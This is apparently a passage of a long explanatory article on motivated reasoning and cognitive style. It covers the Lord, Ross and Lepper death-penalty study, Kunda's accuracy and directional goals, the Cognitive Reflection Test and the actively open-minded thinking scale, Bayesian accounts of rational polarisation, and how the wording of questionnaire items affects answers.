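# Cognitive style and motivated reasoning: whether some minds are less biased, and how to measure it

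## What motivated reasoning, cognitive style and conformity are

Motivated reasoning occurs when a person's wish for a particular conclusion, and not only a wish to be accurate, affects how they find and weigh evidence. Psychologists have reported it in people's reasoning about the death penalty, gun control, climate change, veganism and the health effects of coffee. They are much less sure whether some people do it less than others. The most likely candidates are people who habitually stop and think, people who believe that people should weigh contrary evidence, and people who are little influenced by the opinions of a group.

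An experiment that Lord, Ross and Lepper published in 1979 shows the basic effect. They had 48 Stanford undergraduates, half of them firm supporters of capital punishment and half firm opponents, read about two studies of whether the death penalty deters murder. One study found that it does and the other that it does not. The researchers had invented both studies and varied which research method went with which finding. The students then rated how convincing each study was, on a scale from −8 to 8. Supporters gave the pro-deterrence study 1.4 on average and the anti-deterrence study −1.8. Opponents gave them −2.1 and 0.1. Each group found the study that supported its view more convincing than the other group did.

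Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, reproduced this pattern by running the same procedure online with 118 people. Supporters rated the two studies 4.0 and −0.1, and opponents rated them −1.5 and 0.7. The Stanford students had also reported that the reading pushed them further towards the side they started on, and Lord, Ross and Lepper concluded that mixed evidence drives people apart. Guess and Coppock dispute that conclusion because every student saw both studies, so the experiment had no control group. When they randomly assigned people to different amounts of evidence for and against, supporters and opponents both moved in the direction of the evidence, so a person can mark a study down for its unwelcome result and still shift a little towards it.

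### Wanting to be accurate and wanting an answer

Most researchers take their definition of motivated reasoning from *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990), a review by the Princeton psychologist Ziva Kunda. It defines a motive as any wish or preference about the outcome of reasoning, and distinguishes two kinds of goal. People with an accuracy goal want the right answer, whatever it is, while people with a directional goal want a particular answer. On Kunda's account, both goals affect reasoning by influencing which memories, beliefs and rules of inference people use. People who want to be accurate choose the methods they think best, while people who want a particular answer choose the ones most likely to produce it.

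Experimenters create accuracy goals by making mistakes matter more to participants without making any one answer more attractive. Philip Tetlock told some participants in a simulated murder trial that they would have to justify their judgments to others. They gave less undue weight to the evidence they saw first. The warning worked only if they got it before reading the evidence, which suggests that it changed how they took the evidence in. But trying harder does not always help. In another of Tetlock's experiments, people who expected to justify their predictions about a person paid more attention to irrelevant facts and so made worse predictions.

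One of the clearest demonstrations of the effect of directional goals in Kunda's review is an experiment by Klein and Kunda. Participants expected to play a history trivia game with a man who would be either their partner or their opponent, and they first saw him answer a sample of questions perfectly. Future partners rated him better at history than future opponents did. The future opponents also thought that luck mattered more in the game and that the average student was better at it, both of which make a perfect score less impressive. Yet even they rated him above average, so the evidence limited how far their goals could bias their judgment.

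Kunda's theory includes that limit. People try to construct a case for the conclusion they want that would persuade a neutral observer, and if they cannot, they give the conclusion up. They do not notice that their search for supporting material was lopsided, so they keep an "illusion of objectivity", a phrase Kunda borrowed. The Stanford students fit this account. They made respectable complaints about the unwelcome study, such as a small sample or a missing control, and had been able to read a list of possible criticisms first. Before they saw any criticisms, when they knew only the result of a single study, both camps had moved toward that result.

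### Myside bias, belief bias and confirmation bias

Several neighbouring terms overlap with motivated reasoning, and writers often use them loosely.

Myside bias is searching for, judging or producing evidence in a way that favours one's own valued opinions. People asked to write arguments on both sides of a public question tend to produce more for the side they already favour. "Myside bias" describes a pattern in how people handle evidence, whereas "motivated reasoning" refers to a cause, namely a wish. The two usually occur together, but the trivia players had a wish and no prior opinion about the man.

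Belief bias is letting factual knowledge interfere with judging whether an argument is valid. Stanovich and Toplak (2023), in *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*, give this example: all living things need water; roses need water; therefore roses are living things. Many people accept the argument because its conclusion is true, but it is invalid because the premises allow for things that need water and are not alive. The flaw is obvious in another argument of the same form: all dogs are animals; cats are animals; therefore cats are dogs. Nobody has a stake in whether roses are alive, so people make the error because of what they already know about roses.

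Stanovich and Toplak distinguish belief bias from myside bias by the kind of belief involved. Belief bias involves beliefs that observation or expert knowledge could check, such as the claim that health care is the second largest item in the US federal budget. Myside bias involves convictions, which rest partly on values, such as the belief that Americans spend too much on health care. In their example, a visitor to an imaginary planet readily accepts that roses there are always brown but disputes the claim that left-handed people there are morally inferior. Someone practised at setting aside what they know about roses may therefore be no better than anyone else at setting aside a conviction.

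Confirmation bias is the broadest and most loosely used of these terms. In its narrow sense, it means testing an idea by looking for cases that would fit it, whether or not one cares if the idea is true. In everyday use, it often covers myside bias too. A puzzle that Peter Wason devised in 1960 illustrates the narrow sense. People are told that the numbers 2, 4, 6 obey a hidden rule, and they try other triples to discover it. Someone who suspects "even numbers going up by two" will typically try 8, 10, 12, get a yes, and grow more confident. The actual rule is any three numbers in increasing order, and only a triple that broke the suspected rule, such as 1, 2, 3, would have exposed the mistake. Participants make this mistake even though they have no preference about what the rule is.

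### What the definition leaves open

Thirty-five years after Kunda's review, Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) argue in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* that motivated reasoning is a robust effect, but that researchers have not settled what triggers it, how it works, or how to recognise it in a given judgment.

Under Kunda's definition, any wish can trigger motivated reasoning, including the wish to keep enjoying coffee. Others suspect that a wish biases reasoning only when it touches a person's sense of who they are, so a coffee drinker resists bad news about coffee because drinking it is part of their identity. The mechanism may be that people apply different rules to welcome and unwelcome evidence, or that they apply the same rules but check the unwelcome evidence harder. Memory and reading habits are poor guides to whether someone is biased, because a person who remembers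 an awkward fact about a favourite politician may be fair-minded or may be preparing an excuse. Hutmacher and colleagues therefore think the bias shows most clearly in how people judge evidence.

The hardest problem is recognising motivated reasoning, because people mostly want their existing beliefs to be true. When a supporter of the death penalty doubts a study that found no deterrent effect, the doubt may come from wanting deterrence to work or from an honest prior belief that it does, and their rating of the study would look the same either way. Kunda tried to separate the two with an article claiming that caffeine is dangerous for women. Women who drank a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who drank little. Men, who presumably held the same beliefs about caffeine but had nothing to fear from the article, showed no such difference. Among women, the difference appeared only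 when the article called the risk serious.

More recently, Celniker (2022), in *Blinding Evaluations of Scientific Evidence Reveals and Reduces Partisan Biases*, randomly assigned people to rate the methods of a politically charged study either before or after they learned its result. Ratings made before people knew the result serve as a benchmark, because the result could not influence them. The experiments also asked separately whether people favoured a policy and whether they thought it worked. Celniker and Ditto (2024) report in *Of preferences and priors* that, across four experiments with 4,010 people, preferences and prior beliefs each biased the ratings of people who knew the result. Most of the bias came from rating unwelcome studies lower, with less evidence that people rated welcome ones higher. This is good but not conclusive evidence that preferences bias judgment independently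 of prior beliefs, since people may say a policy works because they like it.

Even a perfect separation would not settle whether the bias is a mistake. One view is that a person with good grounds for a belief is entitled to expect flaws in a study that contradicts it, much as a chemist would doubt a report of a perpetual motion machine. The other is that a sample of 200 is equally adequate whichever way the result falls. Hutmacher and colleagues point out that the first defence is only as strong as the person's reasons for forming the belief, and that no experiment can decide which standard is right. Celniker's benchmark fits the second view. It is a good measure of whether the result changed a person's opinion of the method, but it doesn't measure how much they should then change their mind.

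### Intuition, analysis and ability

Psychologists commonly distinguish fast processing, which takes little effort or attention, from slower processing, which takes concentration and the use of learned rules. Stanovich and West named these System 1 and System 2. For example, people use System 1 to recognise a teacher's face and System 2 to work out the square root of 19,163.

Some problems set the two against each other. Frederick (2005), in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, asked how much a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Most people think at once of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. If the ball costs *x* cents, the bat costs *x* + 100, so 2*x* + 100 = 110 and the ball costs 5 cents.

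Frederick had several reasons to think that the wrong answer comes first even to people who get it right. In the margins of the answer sheets, people had crossed out 10 and written 5, never the reverse. Those who answered 10 cents guessed that 92 percent of people would solve the problem, while those who answered 5 cents guessed 62 percent, presumably because they had felt the temptation themselves. And people did far better on a similar puzzle about a banana and a bagel costing 37 cents, where no easy answer comes to mind. The Cognitive Reflection Test, or CRT, consists of the bat and ball problem and two other puzzles with tempting wrong answers. The blog post *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later* describes a follow-up on the original problem by Meyer and Frederick, with 59 studies and over 73,000 participants.

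Nearly everyone who avoids answering 10 cents gets to 5 cents, so for most people the difficulty is stopping to check, not the arithmetic. This is roughly the difference between cognitive style and cognitive ability. Ability is how well a person can think, and psychologists measure it with intelligence tests and tasks that test memory and speed. Style is how a person tends to think when nobody tells them how: whether they gather information before deciding, look for other points of view, or trust the first thing that comes to mind. Stanovich and Toplak observe that intelligence tests have clear instructions and no trick questions, so the scores are a poor guide to whether a person would use a skill unprompted. For example, someone who can define a control group in an exam may never think to ask for one when reading about a miracle diet.

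In practice, cognitive style is hard to separate from cognitive ability. About half of the 61 people Frederick tested at MIT missed at least one of the three puzzles, which is hard to explain by ability alone. Yet Frederick presented the test as a measure of one type of cognitive ability, and people do need some arithmetic to pass it. Style can also be measured by questionnaire. On a scale of actively open-minded thinking (AOT), the willingness to weigh contrary evidence and revise opinions, people rate how far they agree with statements such as "Changing your mind is a sign of weakness." Their answers show what they consider good thinking, which may differ from how they actually think.

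### Following a group

Conformity is changing what one says or believes to match other people. Informational influence is following others because their view seems to be evidence, as when a tourist who cannot read the menu orders what the locals are eating. Normative influence is following others to gain approval or avoid disapproval. For example, a guest may praise a dinner because everyone else has praised it.

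Conformity also varies in depth. Compliance is agreeing with a group only in public, while private acceptance means also believing what the group says. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, a group of actors gave plainly wrong answers about the length of a line. A participant who repeated their answer might have been complying or might have believed it, and researchers could not tell which from the spoken answer alone. To find out, researchers usually have to ask people again in private.

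Conformity and motivated reasoning are mixed together in politics. Cohen (2003) showed people a proposed welfare policy and varied which party appeared to back it. In experiments of this sort, partisans tend to prefer a policy when their own party supports it. Celniker notes that a voter who thinks one party is usually right can sensibly treat its backing as information about a complicated bill (informational influence), so the preference need not be tribal loyalty. The voter may also not want to disagree with friends (normative influence), or may want the party to be right (a directional goal). All three can produce the same survey answer, so a study has to be designed to distinguish them.

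### Two separate questions

The question of whether some minds are less biased combines two questions that need different evidence. The first is whether people differ stably in this bias, so that someone who judges evidence unfairly on gun control this month will do so again next month, and on immigration too. The second is whether cognitive style explains any such differences.

People may not differ consistently in how biased they are. Stanovich and Toplak report that people who show strong myside bias on one issue don't tend to show it on others, while some issues reliably provoke more of it. They suggest that the bias may belong more to particular beliefs than to particular people. If so, there is little difference between people for thinking style to explain. Even if people do differ, the reason might be that some care more about politics, rather than their thinking style. Style could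 also either reduce bias or increase it. A reflective person might catch a wishful conclusion the way they catch "10 cents", or might use the extra thought to justify it better.

Resisting a group may be different from resisting one's own wishes. A juror who holds out alone against eleven others may be protecting a conviction that no evidence could change. Another juror might give in to the group on everything and still read an article on the dangers of coffee fairly, whether or not they drink it. For a committed partisan, group pressure and personal wishes often coincide, because the group's position is also what the person wants to be true. When they differ, a test of independence from others may measure very little of a person's fairness to evidence.

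## Theory: why analytic thinking might reduce bias, increase it or make no difference

Some psychologists theorize that reflection helps people catch their wishful conclusions, and others that it helps people justify them. Keith Stanovich has proposed that the bias depends on the kind of belief at stake and that careful thinking makes little difference. If the first theory is right, reflective political opponents should disagree less about the evidence than opponents who rely on intuition. They should disagree more if the second is right, and about as much if Stanovich is right.

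### Reflection as correction

Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, psychologists who study misinformation, argue that people believe false political headlines mostly because they don't stop to think, not because they want the headlines to be true. Maglić, Pavlović and Franc (2021), in *Analytic Thinking and Political Orientation in the Corona Crisis*, call the wider view behind this argument "classical reasoning" or "reflectionist". It treats political errors much like the wrong answer to the bat and ball problem. An answer comes to mind at once, and to correct it, a person has to suspect that it is wrong, hold it back, and work out a better one. Stanovich and Toplak stress the last step, because holding back an answer achieves nothing unless the person can replace it. People find the replacement by imagining that their first idea is false and asking what would follow.

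To do all this, a person needs enough ability, the willingness to make an effort, and some relevant knowledge. Someone who has never heard of control groups will not notice that a study lacks one, and a person who already believes a conspiracy theory will reason from false premises, however carefully.

If reflection mainly corrects errors, people who do well on the Cognitive Reflection Test should judge claims more accurately whichever side the claims help, and high-scoring supporters of rival parties should agree more about the facts than low-scoring ones. But people have to suspect their first answer before they can correct it. In the test's bat-and-ball problem, anyone who adds up the two prices can see that 10 cents is wrong. A partisan who complains that an unwelcome study used a small sample may be right about the sample, and nothing prompts them to ask whether they would have complained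 about a welcome study of the same size. Stanovich and Toplak suggest that many tests of myside bias give people no such prompt, so reflective people never get to use their skill.

### Reflection as defence

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, expects skilled reasoners to use their skill to protect beliefs that mark them as members of a group. He calls this identity-protective cognition. In *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*, the philosophers Glüer-Pagin and Spectre (2024) set out his argument. Some positions on factual questions, such as the denial of climate change in some conservative American groups, have become badges of membership. One person's opinion about climate change has no effect on the climate, but a person whose opinion the group rejects can lose friends, trust and sometimes work. Kahan therefore thinks it can be rational, in a practical sense, to keep the group's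 belief, even though this doesn't make the belief true. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre doubt that keeping it always benefits the person, because doubt about covid vaccines also became a badge in some groups, and members who refused vaccination risked their lives.

According to the theory of motivated System 2 reasoning, people who are good at careful thought are also better at defending their group's position, so the most skilled partisans should disagree most. Kahan and his colleagues tested this with a table of numbers, randomly reversing which conclusion it supported. Researchers disagree about how skill would produce such a pattern. The political scientists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge compared knowledge to ammunition, since well-informed people have more facts to use against unwelcome ones. Kahan's simpler explanation of his own experiment is that the table misleads at a glance, and people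 who dislike their first impression have a reason to check it. The more numerate among them then work out the correct answer, while people who like their first impression stop there.

Glüer-Pagin and Spectre argue that Kahan's explanation involves "plenty of motivation to reason" but no motivated reasoning. Kahan defines politically motivated reasoning as adjusting the weight of evidence to suit one's identity, and nobody in his explanation does that, because numerate people either calculate correctly or do not calculate. The objection is partly about definitions, since on Kunda's broader account a wish that affects when a person stops checking still affects their reasoning. But the difference matters for what might help, because a reminder to check every result would help people who merely stop early and do little for people who check and then discount what they find.

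The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber also expect people to reason in favour of their own side, even when nothing threatens their identity. They argue that reasoning evolved so that people could persuade others and judge others' attempts to persuade them. Someone trying to persuade has little use for points against their own case and can leave an opponent to supply them. A person who reasons alone will mostly find reasons for what they already think, and a more able person may find more of them. People judge others' arguments more strictly than their own, so discussion among people who disagree should correct errors they miss when reasoning alone. Kahan has less reason to expect this, since a person's group may be watching the discussion.

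### Bias in beliefs more than in people

Stanovich and Toplak doubt that thinking style does much to increase or reduce myside bias. Using terms from the social psychologist Robert Abelson, they call a belief testable if observation or expert knowledge can settle it, and distal if not. The belief that Americans spend too much on health care, for example, is distal. Distal beliefs that express a person's values easily become convictions, which the person cares about, has thought about a good deal, and feels personally involved in. Some convictions come from protected values, which people refuse to trade for money or other benefits. Just thinking about violating one often makes them angry. People almost always believe they could give good arguments for their convictions, but often they can't.

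This distinction might explain why education and ability reduce belief bias much more than myside bias. People learn many of their convictions from their parents before they are old enough to question them, and reflective people may fail to set these convictions aside even when they notice the conflict. Stanovich and Toplak look for an explanation in memetics, which studies how ideas spread and last because of their own features. Some beliefs may be better than others at surviving contrary evidence, whoever holds them.

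If so, the issue would predict how biased someone is better than a test of their thinking style would. Jonathan Baron, the psychologist who first described actively open-minded thinking, has a milder explanation, which is that people who endorse open-minded standards follow them on most subjects but sometimes fail to where they feel strongly committed. An open-minded style should then still reduce bias on subjects people care less about, and researchers who only ask about abortion and gun control would miss the effect.

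One difficulty for Stanovich's theory is that the same belief about farm animals may be a conviction for a vegan and a passing opinion for an indifferent neighbour. If some people have convictions about nearly everything, they will be biased about nearly everything, and so more biased in general than other people. For the theory to hold, convictions must resist evidence, and people must also have convictions about a fairly similar number of issues, at least among those that researchers ask about.

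### The Bayesian benchmark

People with different opinions can react differently to the same evidence without wanting anything to be true. To work out how much difference to expect, researchers can use a Bayesian benchmark, which is the belief a person should reach from their prior and the evidence by the rules of probability. The prior is how probable the person thinks a claim is before seeing the evidence, and the posterior is how probable they think it is afterwards. The likelihood ratio expresses the strength of the evidence: how many times more probable that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes's rule is then

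posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

Suppose two people disagree about whether curfews for teenagers reduce crime. The supporter puts the probability that they do at 0.8, and the doubter puts it at 0.2. Both read a study that found less crime under curfews, and both agree that this result is three times as likely if curfews reduce crime as it is if they don't.

- The supporter's odds go from 4 to 1 up to 12 to 1, a probability of 12/13, or about 0.92.
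- The doubter's odds go from 1 to 4 up to 3 to 4, a probability of 3/7, or about 0.43.

Both have moved in the same direction, but they still disagree. The doubter's probability has risen by 0.23 and the supporter's by 0.12, although both gave the study the same weight. A researcher who compared only the size of the changes would wrongly conclude that the supporter was less responsive to evidence.

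The second example concerns a source that is either perfectly reliable or no better than a coin flip, with even odds between the two. When asked whether curfews reduce crime, it says yes. The supporter expects a reliable source to say yes with probability 0.8 and a coin flip to do so with probability 0.5. The even odds cancel, so the supporter should now think the source is reliable with probability 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.5), or about 0.62. The doubter's figure is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.5), or about 0.29. The supporter therefore trusts the source more than the doubter does, and neither has made a mistake. *Confirmation bias emerges from an approximation to Bayesian reasoning* (Pilgrim, Sanborn and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar model, in which even a reliable source is right only 75 percent of the time. Its everyday example is a friend who says that Elvis Presley is outside, which would make most people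 start to doubt the friend.

So it can be sound to rate a study by whether one agrees with it, and the Stanford students who preferred the study on their own side could have been doing that. People who rate a source differently can still treat its report as equally strong evidence. The source in the example has a 0.75 probability of reporting that curfews work if they do, and a 0.25 probability if they don't. The likelihood ratio is again 3, so the supporter and the doubter again reach 0.92 and 0.43.

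The doubter and the supporter go wrong if they count the same report twice. Suppose the doubter lowers the source's reliability to 0.29 because it reported yes, then uses that lower figure to weigh the same yes. The likelihood ratio falls from 3 to 1.8, and the doubter ends at 0.31 instead of 0.43. The supporter, doing the same, ends at 0.94. Lord, Ross and Lepper made a similar criticism of the students in their study. They thought it reasonable to judge new evidence by past knowledge, but faulted the students for then using that evidence to strengthen the belief they had judged it by.

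Pilgrim and colleagues show how people could make a related mistake without wanting either answer to be true. After the source says yes, the doubter's two opinions depend on each other, because if the source is reliable then curfews must work. Nobody could remember every such link, since 300 yes-or-no beliefs have about 10^90 possible combinations. Pilgrim and colleagues suppose that people instead store each belief separately and forget how it depends on the others. They simulated people with priors of 0.8 and 0.2 who had the same neutral view of two sources, one arguing for a claim and one against. Those who forgot the links became more extreme on both sides, but those who remembered them did not.

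Pilgrim and colleagues cite an experiment by David Redlawsk that fits this account. In a simulated election, people who judged information as it arrived came to like their preferred candidate more after bad news about them. Redlawsk told others to memorise the information and to expect to justify their choice, and they came to like their candidate less. But expecting to justify a choice also gives people an accuracy goal, which is how Redlawsk explained the result, so the experiment doesn't show whether memory or the accuracy goal made the difference.

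### Whether polarisation can be rational

In the curfew example, both people moved towards the evidence. Philosophers and psychologists also argue about cases in which two people see the same evidence and move further apart. Kelly (2008), in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, discusses two people who disagree about whether capital punishment deters murder. Kelly argues that people have limited time and do well to spend it on evidence that surprises them. Because people usually find more flaws in a study they examine closely, the two can read the same two studies and learn about different flaws, and each can respond reasonably to what they know. *Virtuous and Vicious Selective Scrutiny* (2021) contrasts this with "Kripkean dogmatism", the practice of dismissing contrary evidence by reflex. Kelly's defence works only if people don't realise how unevenly they have searched.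 Someone who knows that they looked for flaws in only one study shouldn't be impressed to have found flaws only there.

*Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) shows that people's beliefs can rationally move apart even if they examine the evidence equally. This can happen if they disagree about something else that affects what the evidence means. For example, two spectators of an unfinished chess game may agree that white is winning but draw opposite conclusions about who is the better player, because one thinks Smith is playing white and the other thinks Jones is. Beliefs cannot rationally move apart in a simple case like the curfew study, where both people agree on how probable the result is if the claim is true and if it is false.

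Jern and colleagues apply this to the death penalty experiment. Suppose that when expert opinion is right, 90 percent of studies find the truth, and when it is wrong, studies come out either way equally often. Two studies will then contradict each other 50 percent of the time if the experts are wrong, but only 18 percent of the time if they are right. A supporter thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the death penalty deters crime and an 80 percent chance that most experts deny this. Two contradictory studies should make the supporter suspect that the experts are wrong, which raises the probability of deterrence to about 88 percent. For an opponent who thinks that most experts believe in deterrence, the probability falls from 20 percent to about 12 percent.

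Jern and colleagues claim only that the students could have thought this way, given the data. Their model doesn't explain why, in two similar experiments, the opinions of people with strong views moved further apart and those of people with weak views didn't. Guess and Coppock's results also suggest that this kind of divergence may be uncommon.

Kevin Dorst, a philosopher at MIT, thinks that standard models of this kind miss the familiar fact that people can often predict which way their own opinions will change. A student who leaves for a liberal university can expect to become more liberal. In a standard Bayesian model, no rational person can expect this, because someone who expects to find good reasons for a belief should already hold it more strongly.

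Dorst (2023), in *Rational Polarization*, gets round the problem with ambiguous evidence, which is evidence that people can't be sure how they ought to respond to. In the example, people see a string of letters with gaps, and there is a 50 percent chance that some word fits. People who don't find a word can't tell whether there is none or they have missed it. In Dorst's model, a solver finds a word a quarter of the time, and their confidence that one fits rises to 1. Another quarter of the time they miss a word that is there, but an inkling of it should leave their confidence at 2/3. In the remaining half there is no word, and their confidence should drop to 1/3. The average is about 0.58, up from 0.5, so the solver can expect to become more confident that words fit, although each puzzle should also make them more accurate.

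Looking for flaws in a study is similar, since finding one is clear and finding none is ambiguous. Dorst simulated two groups who began 50 percent confident in a claim and always examined whichever of two studies they expected to make their beliefs more accurate. One group was better at finding flaws in studies for the claim and the other in studies against it, and their beliefs drifted apart. On this model, people who examine more evidence drift further, so careful thinkers could be more divided even if none of them wanted to protect their beliefs. Dorst accepts that someone choosing a lifelong policy for examining evidence would expect to be more accurate if they examined both sides equally. This weakens the defence, because someone who knows about the drift and keeps searching unevenly could have chosen otherwise.

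### Where the prior came from

All these defences take the prior as given. Stanovich says in Quillette's *The Bias That Divides Us* (2019) that judging new data by a prior belief is rational as long as the belief represents real knowledge, and not just a wish that something were true. Bayes's rule covers how to move from a prior to a posterior, but not whether the prior was justified, so someone who believes in curfews only because their friends do can still pass the benchmark perfectly.

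Kahan argues against the Bayesian explanation that partisans doubt unwelcome studies because of their priors. He thinks the wish to fit in with a group produces both the priors and the doubt. Ben Tappin, Pennycook and Rand point out that the partisans in Kahan's experiments differ in their prior beliefs as well as their loyalties, so priors alone could explain why they react differently. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre note that the experiments cannot show whether those priors came from motivated reasoning or from a sensible reading of what the partisans had seen and heard.

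Reflective people might therefore handle a new study better, or they might have formed better beliefs before they saw it. An experiment that adjusts for prior beliefs measures only how people handle the new study, so it may miss a real benefit of reflection in forming those beliefs.

### Results that would count against each theory

The view that reflection corrects errors would be less plausible if reflective partisans judged the same evidence more lopsidedly than unreflective partisans with the same priors. The priors need to match because, as Glüer-Pagin and Spectre point out, numerate people may also be better informed, which would give them firmer beliefs and better grounds for doubting a source. The view would also be less plausible if getting people to think longer left their judgments as lopsided as before.

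Kahan's theory would fail if the gap between partisans stayed the same or shrank as skill rose, in studies large enough to detect the widening he expects. Mercier and Sperber could accept that result more easily, since they expect everyone to favour their own side. They would have more trouble with evidence that people who think alone correct their arguments just as well as people who discuss theirs with opponents.

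Stanovich's theory would be less plausible if people who judged evidence unfairly on gun control also did so on unrelated subjects, and did so again months later. It would be harder to interpret a finding that bias on one subject doesn't predict bias on another. Bias may depend on the belief rather than the person, or the test may measure each person's bias too poorly to show a pattern.

The claim that priors explain everything can also be tested, since it would fail if people with the same prior but different wishes judged the same evidence differently. Kunda's caffeine study came close to this test, but Kunda did not measure the men's and women's initial beliefs about caffeine and assumed they were the same.

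## Questionnaires and tests of thinking style

The theories make different predictions about reflective and open-minded people, so researchers need a way to identify them. Some researchers give people problems with right answers and count how many each person solves. Others use questionnaires that ask people to describe their own thinking, or to say how people in general ought to think. Problems test what people actually do, but only for a few minutes. Questionnaires can cover more of life, but people may not know themselves well, or may give the answer that sounds best.

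| Instrument | What people do | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) | Solve problems with a tempting wrong answer | A drill and a hammer cost $330 together, and the drill costs $300 more. What does the hammer cost? | Number right |
| Numeracy test | Calculate with fractions, percentages and probabilities | If 1 percent of 1,000 tickets win a prize, how many win? | Number right |
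| Need for cognition | Say how much they enjoy effortful thinking | "I prefer complex to simple problems" | Average agreement |
| Actively open-minded thinking (AOT) | Say how people ought to treat evidence and opinions | "A person should always consider new information" | Average agreement |
| Intellectual humility | Say how readily they accept that they may be wrong | "I sometimes find a good argument that challenges some of my firmly held beliefs" | Average agreement |

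### How much of the CRT is arithmetic

A person can fail the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) through haste or poor arithmetic, and psychologists have argued for years about which matters more. Sinayev and Peters (2015), in *Cognitive reflection vs. calculation in decision making*, concluded that the test measures calculation more than reflection. They noted that people need arithmetic even to notice that 10 cents is the wrong price for the ball. In the first of their two studies, calculation skill helped predict performance on other decision problems, and reflection added no predictive power.

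Frederick, who devised the test, and two psychologists who had argued that it was only a maths test then worked together, with others, on *Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait* (Meyer, Attali and colleagues, 2024). They gave 4,407 people eight problems of the CRT kind. On the drill and hammer problem, 26 percent answered correctly and 67 percent gave the tempting but wrong answer of $30. The same people also answered eight maths questions from an American graduate admissions exam that were similarly difficult but had no tempting wrong answers.

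Scores on the two tests correlated at .75. The true overlap is larger, because short tests measure people imperfectly and this weakens any correlation between them:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one test × reliability of the other).

Meyer and colleagues estimated that the two tests would correlate at .88 if both were perfectly reliable. The CRT therefore mostly measures the same differences between people as a maths test does.

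The part of the CRT that doesn't overlap with the maths test still seems to matter. When the researchers used both tests together as predictors, the maths test predicted numeracy better, with a standardised weight of .51 against .22 for the CRT. The CRT better predicted whether people accepted evolution and rejected religion, the paranormal and profound-sounding nonsense (.29 against .17), and was much better at predicting success on trick questions that need little or no maths (.46 against .12).

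The researchers then told people which problems they had got wrong and let them try again. The average score rose from 2.7 to 3.9 out of eight. The second scores were more like maths scores, in that they predicted numeracy better and performance on the trick questions worse. One would expect this if some of the first errors came from not stopping to check. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that their strongest claims depend on the statistical correction for unreliable tests.

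None of these outcomes measured bias towards one's own side. Someone can doubt ghosts and still judge the other party's evidence unfairly. If high scorers are more or less biased than others, researchers also have to measure their maths ability or intelligence before they can attribute the difference to thinking style.

### What people say about their own thinking

Marin, Lindeman and Svedholm-Häkkinen (2024), in *Susceptibility to poor arguments*, gave 1,325 Finns a CRT and questionnaires on need for cognition, intellectual humility and AOT. They measured the reliability of each with Cronbach's alpha, which is roughly the average agreement between the two halves of a test across every way of splitting it. Alpha was .77 for need for cognition, .71 for humility, .66 for AOT and .57 for the CRT, which had only five problems. These values are modest, so the formula above implies that studies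 with such short scales will understate any real connection.

The instruments also agree poorly with each other. In the Finnish sample, correlations among the measures of thinking style and scientific reasoning ranged in size from .05 to .38. According to *Cognitive Reflection Enhances Rationality Without Changing the Underlying Cognitive Processes*, CRT scores did not correlate with how diligent, perfectionist or prudent people said they were, although one would expect careful people to check their answers. "Analytic thinkers" in one study may therefore be quite different people from those in another.

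Another difficulty is that nearly everyone approves of open-mindedness. The Finnish participants, many of them recruited through universities, averaged 4.23 out of 5 on actively open-minded thinking (AOT).

### The AOT scale

Keith Stanovich and Richard West published the first widely used scale of actively open-minded thinking (AOT) in 1997. It grew to 41 items by 2007, partly because the researchers borrowed items from scales of dogmatism and openness. They later cut it to 30, and Stanovich and Toplak now recommend a 13-item version. People rate each statement from 1 (disagree strongly) to 6 (agree strongly), with no neutral option. Agreeing with "People should revise their conclusions in response to relevant new information" raises the score, while agreeing with "Intuition is the best guide in making decisions" lowers it.

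Stanovich and Toplak estimate an alpha of .84 for the new scale, which is good for 13 items. They calculated it from the 12 items that had appeared in the 30-item version, before they reworded some of them.

The 30-item version belongs to their Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking, a set of 20 subtests covering skills such as reasoning about probability and avoiding overconfidence. AOT scores correlated with performance on all 20 subtests, and still predicted performance on 17 of them after the researchers controlled for cognitive ability. People with high scores were also less superstitious, with correlations between −.38 and −.59 in studies using the later versions of the scale.

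This is a surprisingly good record for a questionnaire, since anyone can tick the open-minded answers. Stanovich and Toplak suggest that high scorers are more willing to set aside what they already think while they consider an alternative, which many problems in the 20 subtests require. But judging an unwelcome study fairly also requires this willingness, so if they are right, high scorers should have less myside bias.

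### The word "belief"

Stanovich and Toplak found a fault in their own scale after other researchers reported surprisingly strong links between AOT and religion. Jared Piazza and Justin Landy, for example, had found correlations of −.58 to −.70 between AOT and various measures of religiosity. Stanovich and Toplak's group had usually found correlations of −.25 to −.40 in more than a dozen studies.

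The other researchers had mostly used short forms of the scale, with a high proportion of items about revising beliefs. Five of Piazza and Landy's seven items were of this kind, compared with about a quarter of the 41-item scale. A typical one was "Beliefs should always be revised in response to new information or evidence." It doesn't specify a belief, so people have to think of one. Stanovich and Toplak suspected that religious people thought of their faith, while secular people thought of something like which supermarket has the better deli counter. That would make it easier for secular people to agree, even if they were no more willing to reconsider a belief that mattered to them.

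In an experiment, the word "belief" in questionnaire items on actively open-minded thinking (AOT) affected the answers of highly religious people differently, which strengthened the correlation between AOT and religiosity. Another group of researchers replaced "belief" with "opinion" and saw the correlation with religious belief fall from −.42 to −.20. Stanovich and Toplak now estimate the true correlation at between −.20 and −.30, and the 13-item scale avoids the word. They admit that everyone who wrote the original items was secular, and that they would have noticed the problem sooner if the correlations had gone the other way.

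The difference matters because the short forms are not very reliable. Correcting a correlation of −.65 or −.70 for this unreliability could bring it close to −1, and psychologists would then be telling the public that being religious and being closed-minded are the same thing.

The new wording does not solve the wider problem that answers depend on which opinions people have in mind. A secular person who agrees that people should revise their opinions may be thinking of their opinions about soft drinks. Stanovich and Toplak doubt that the same person would agree as readily if the item mentioned their vote in the last election.

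### The bias that AOT does not predict

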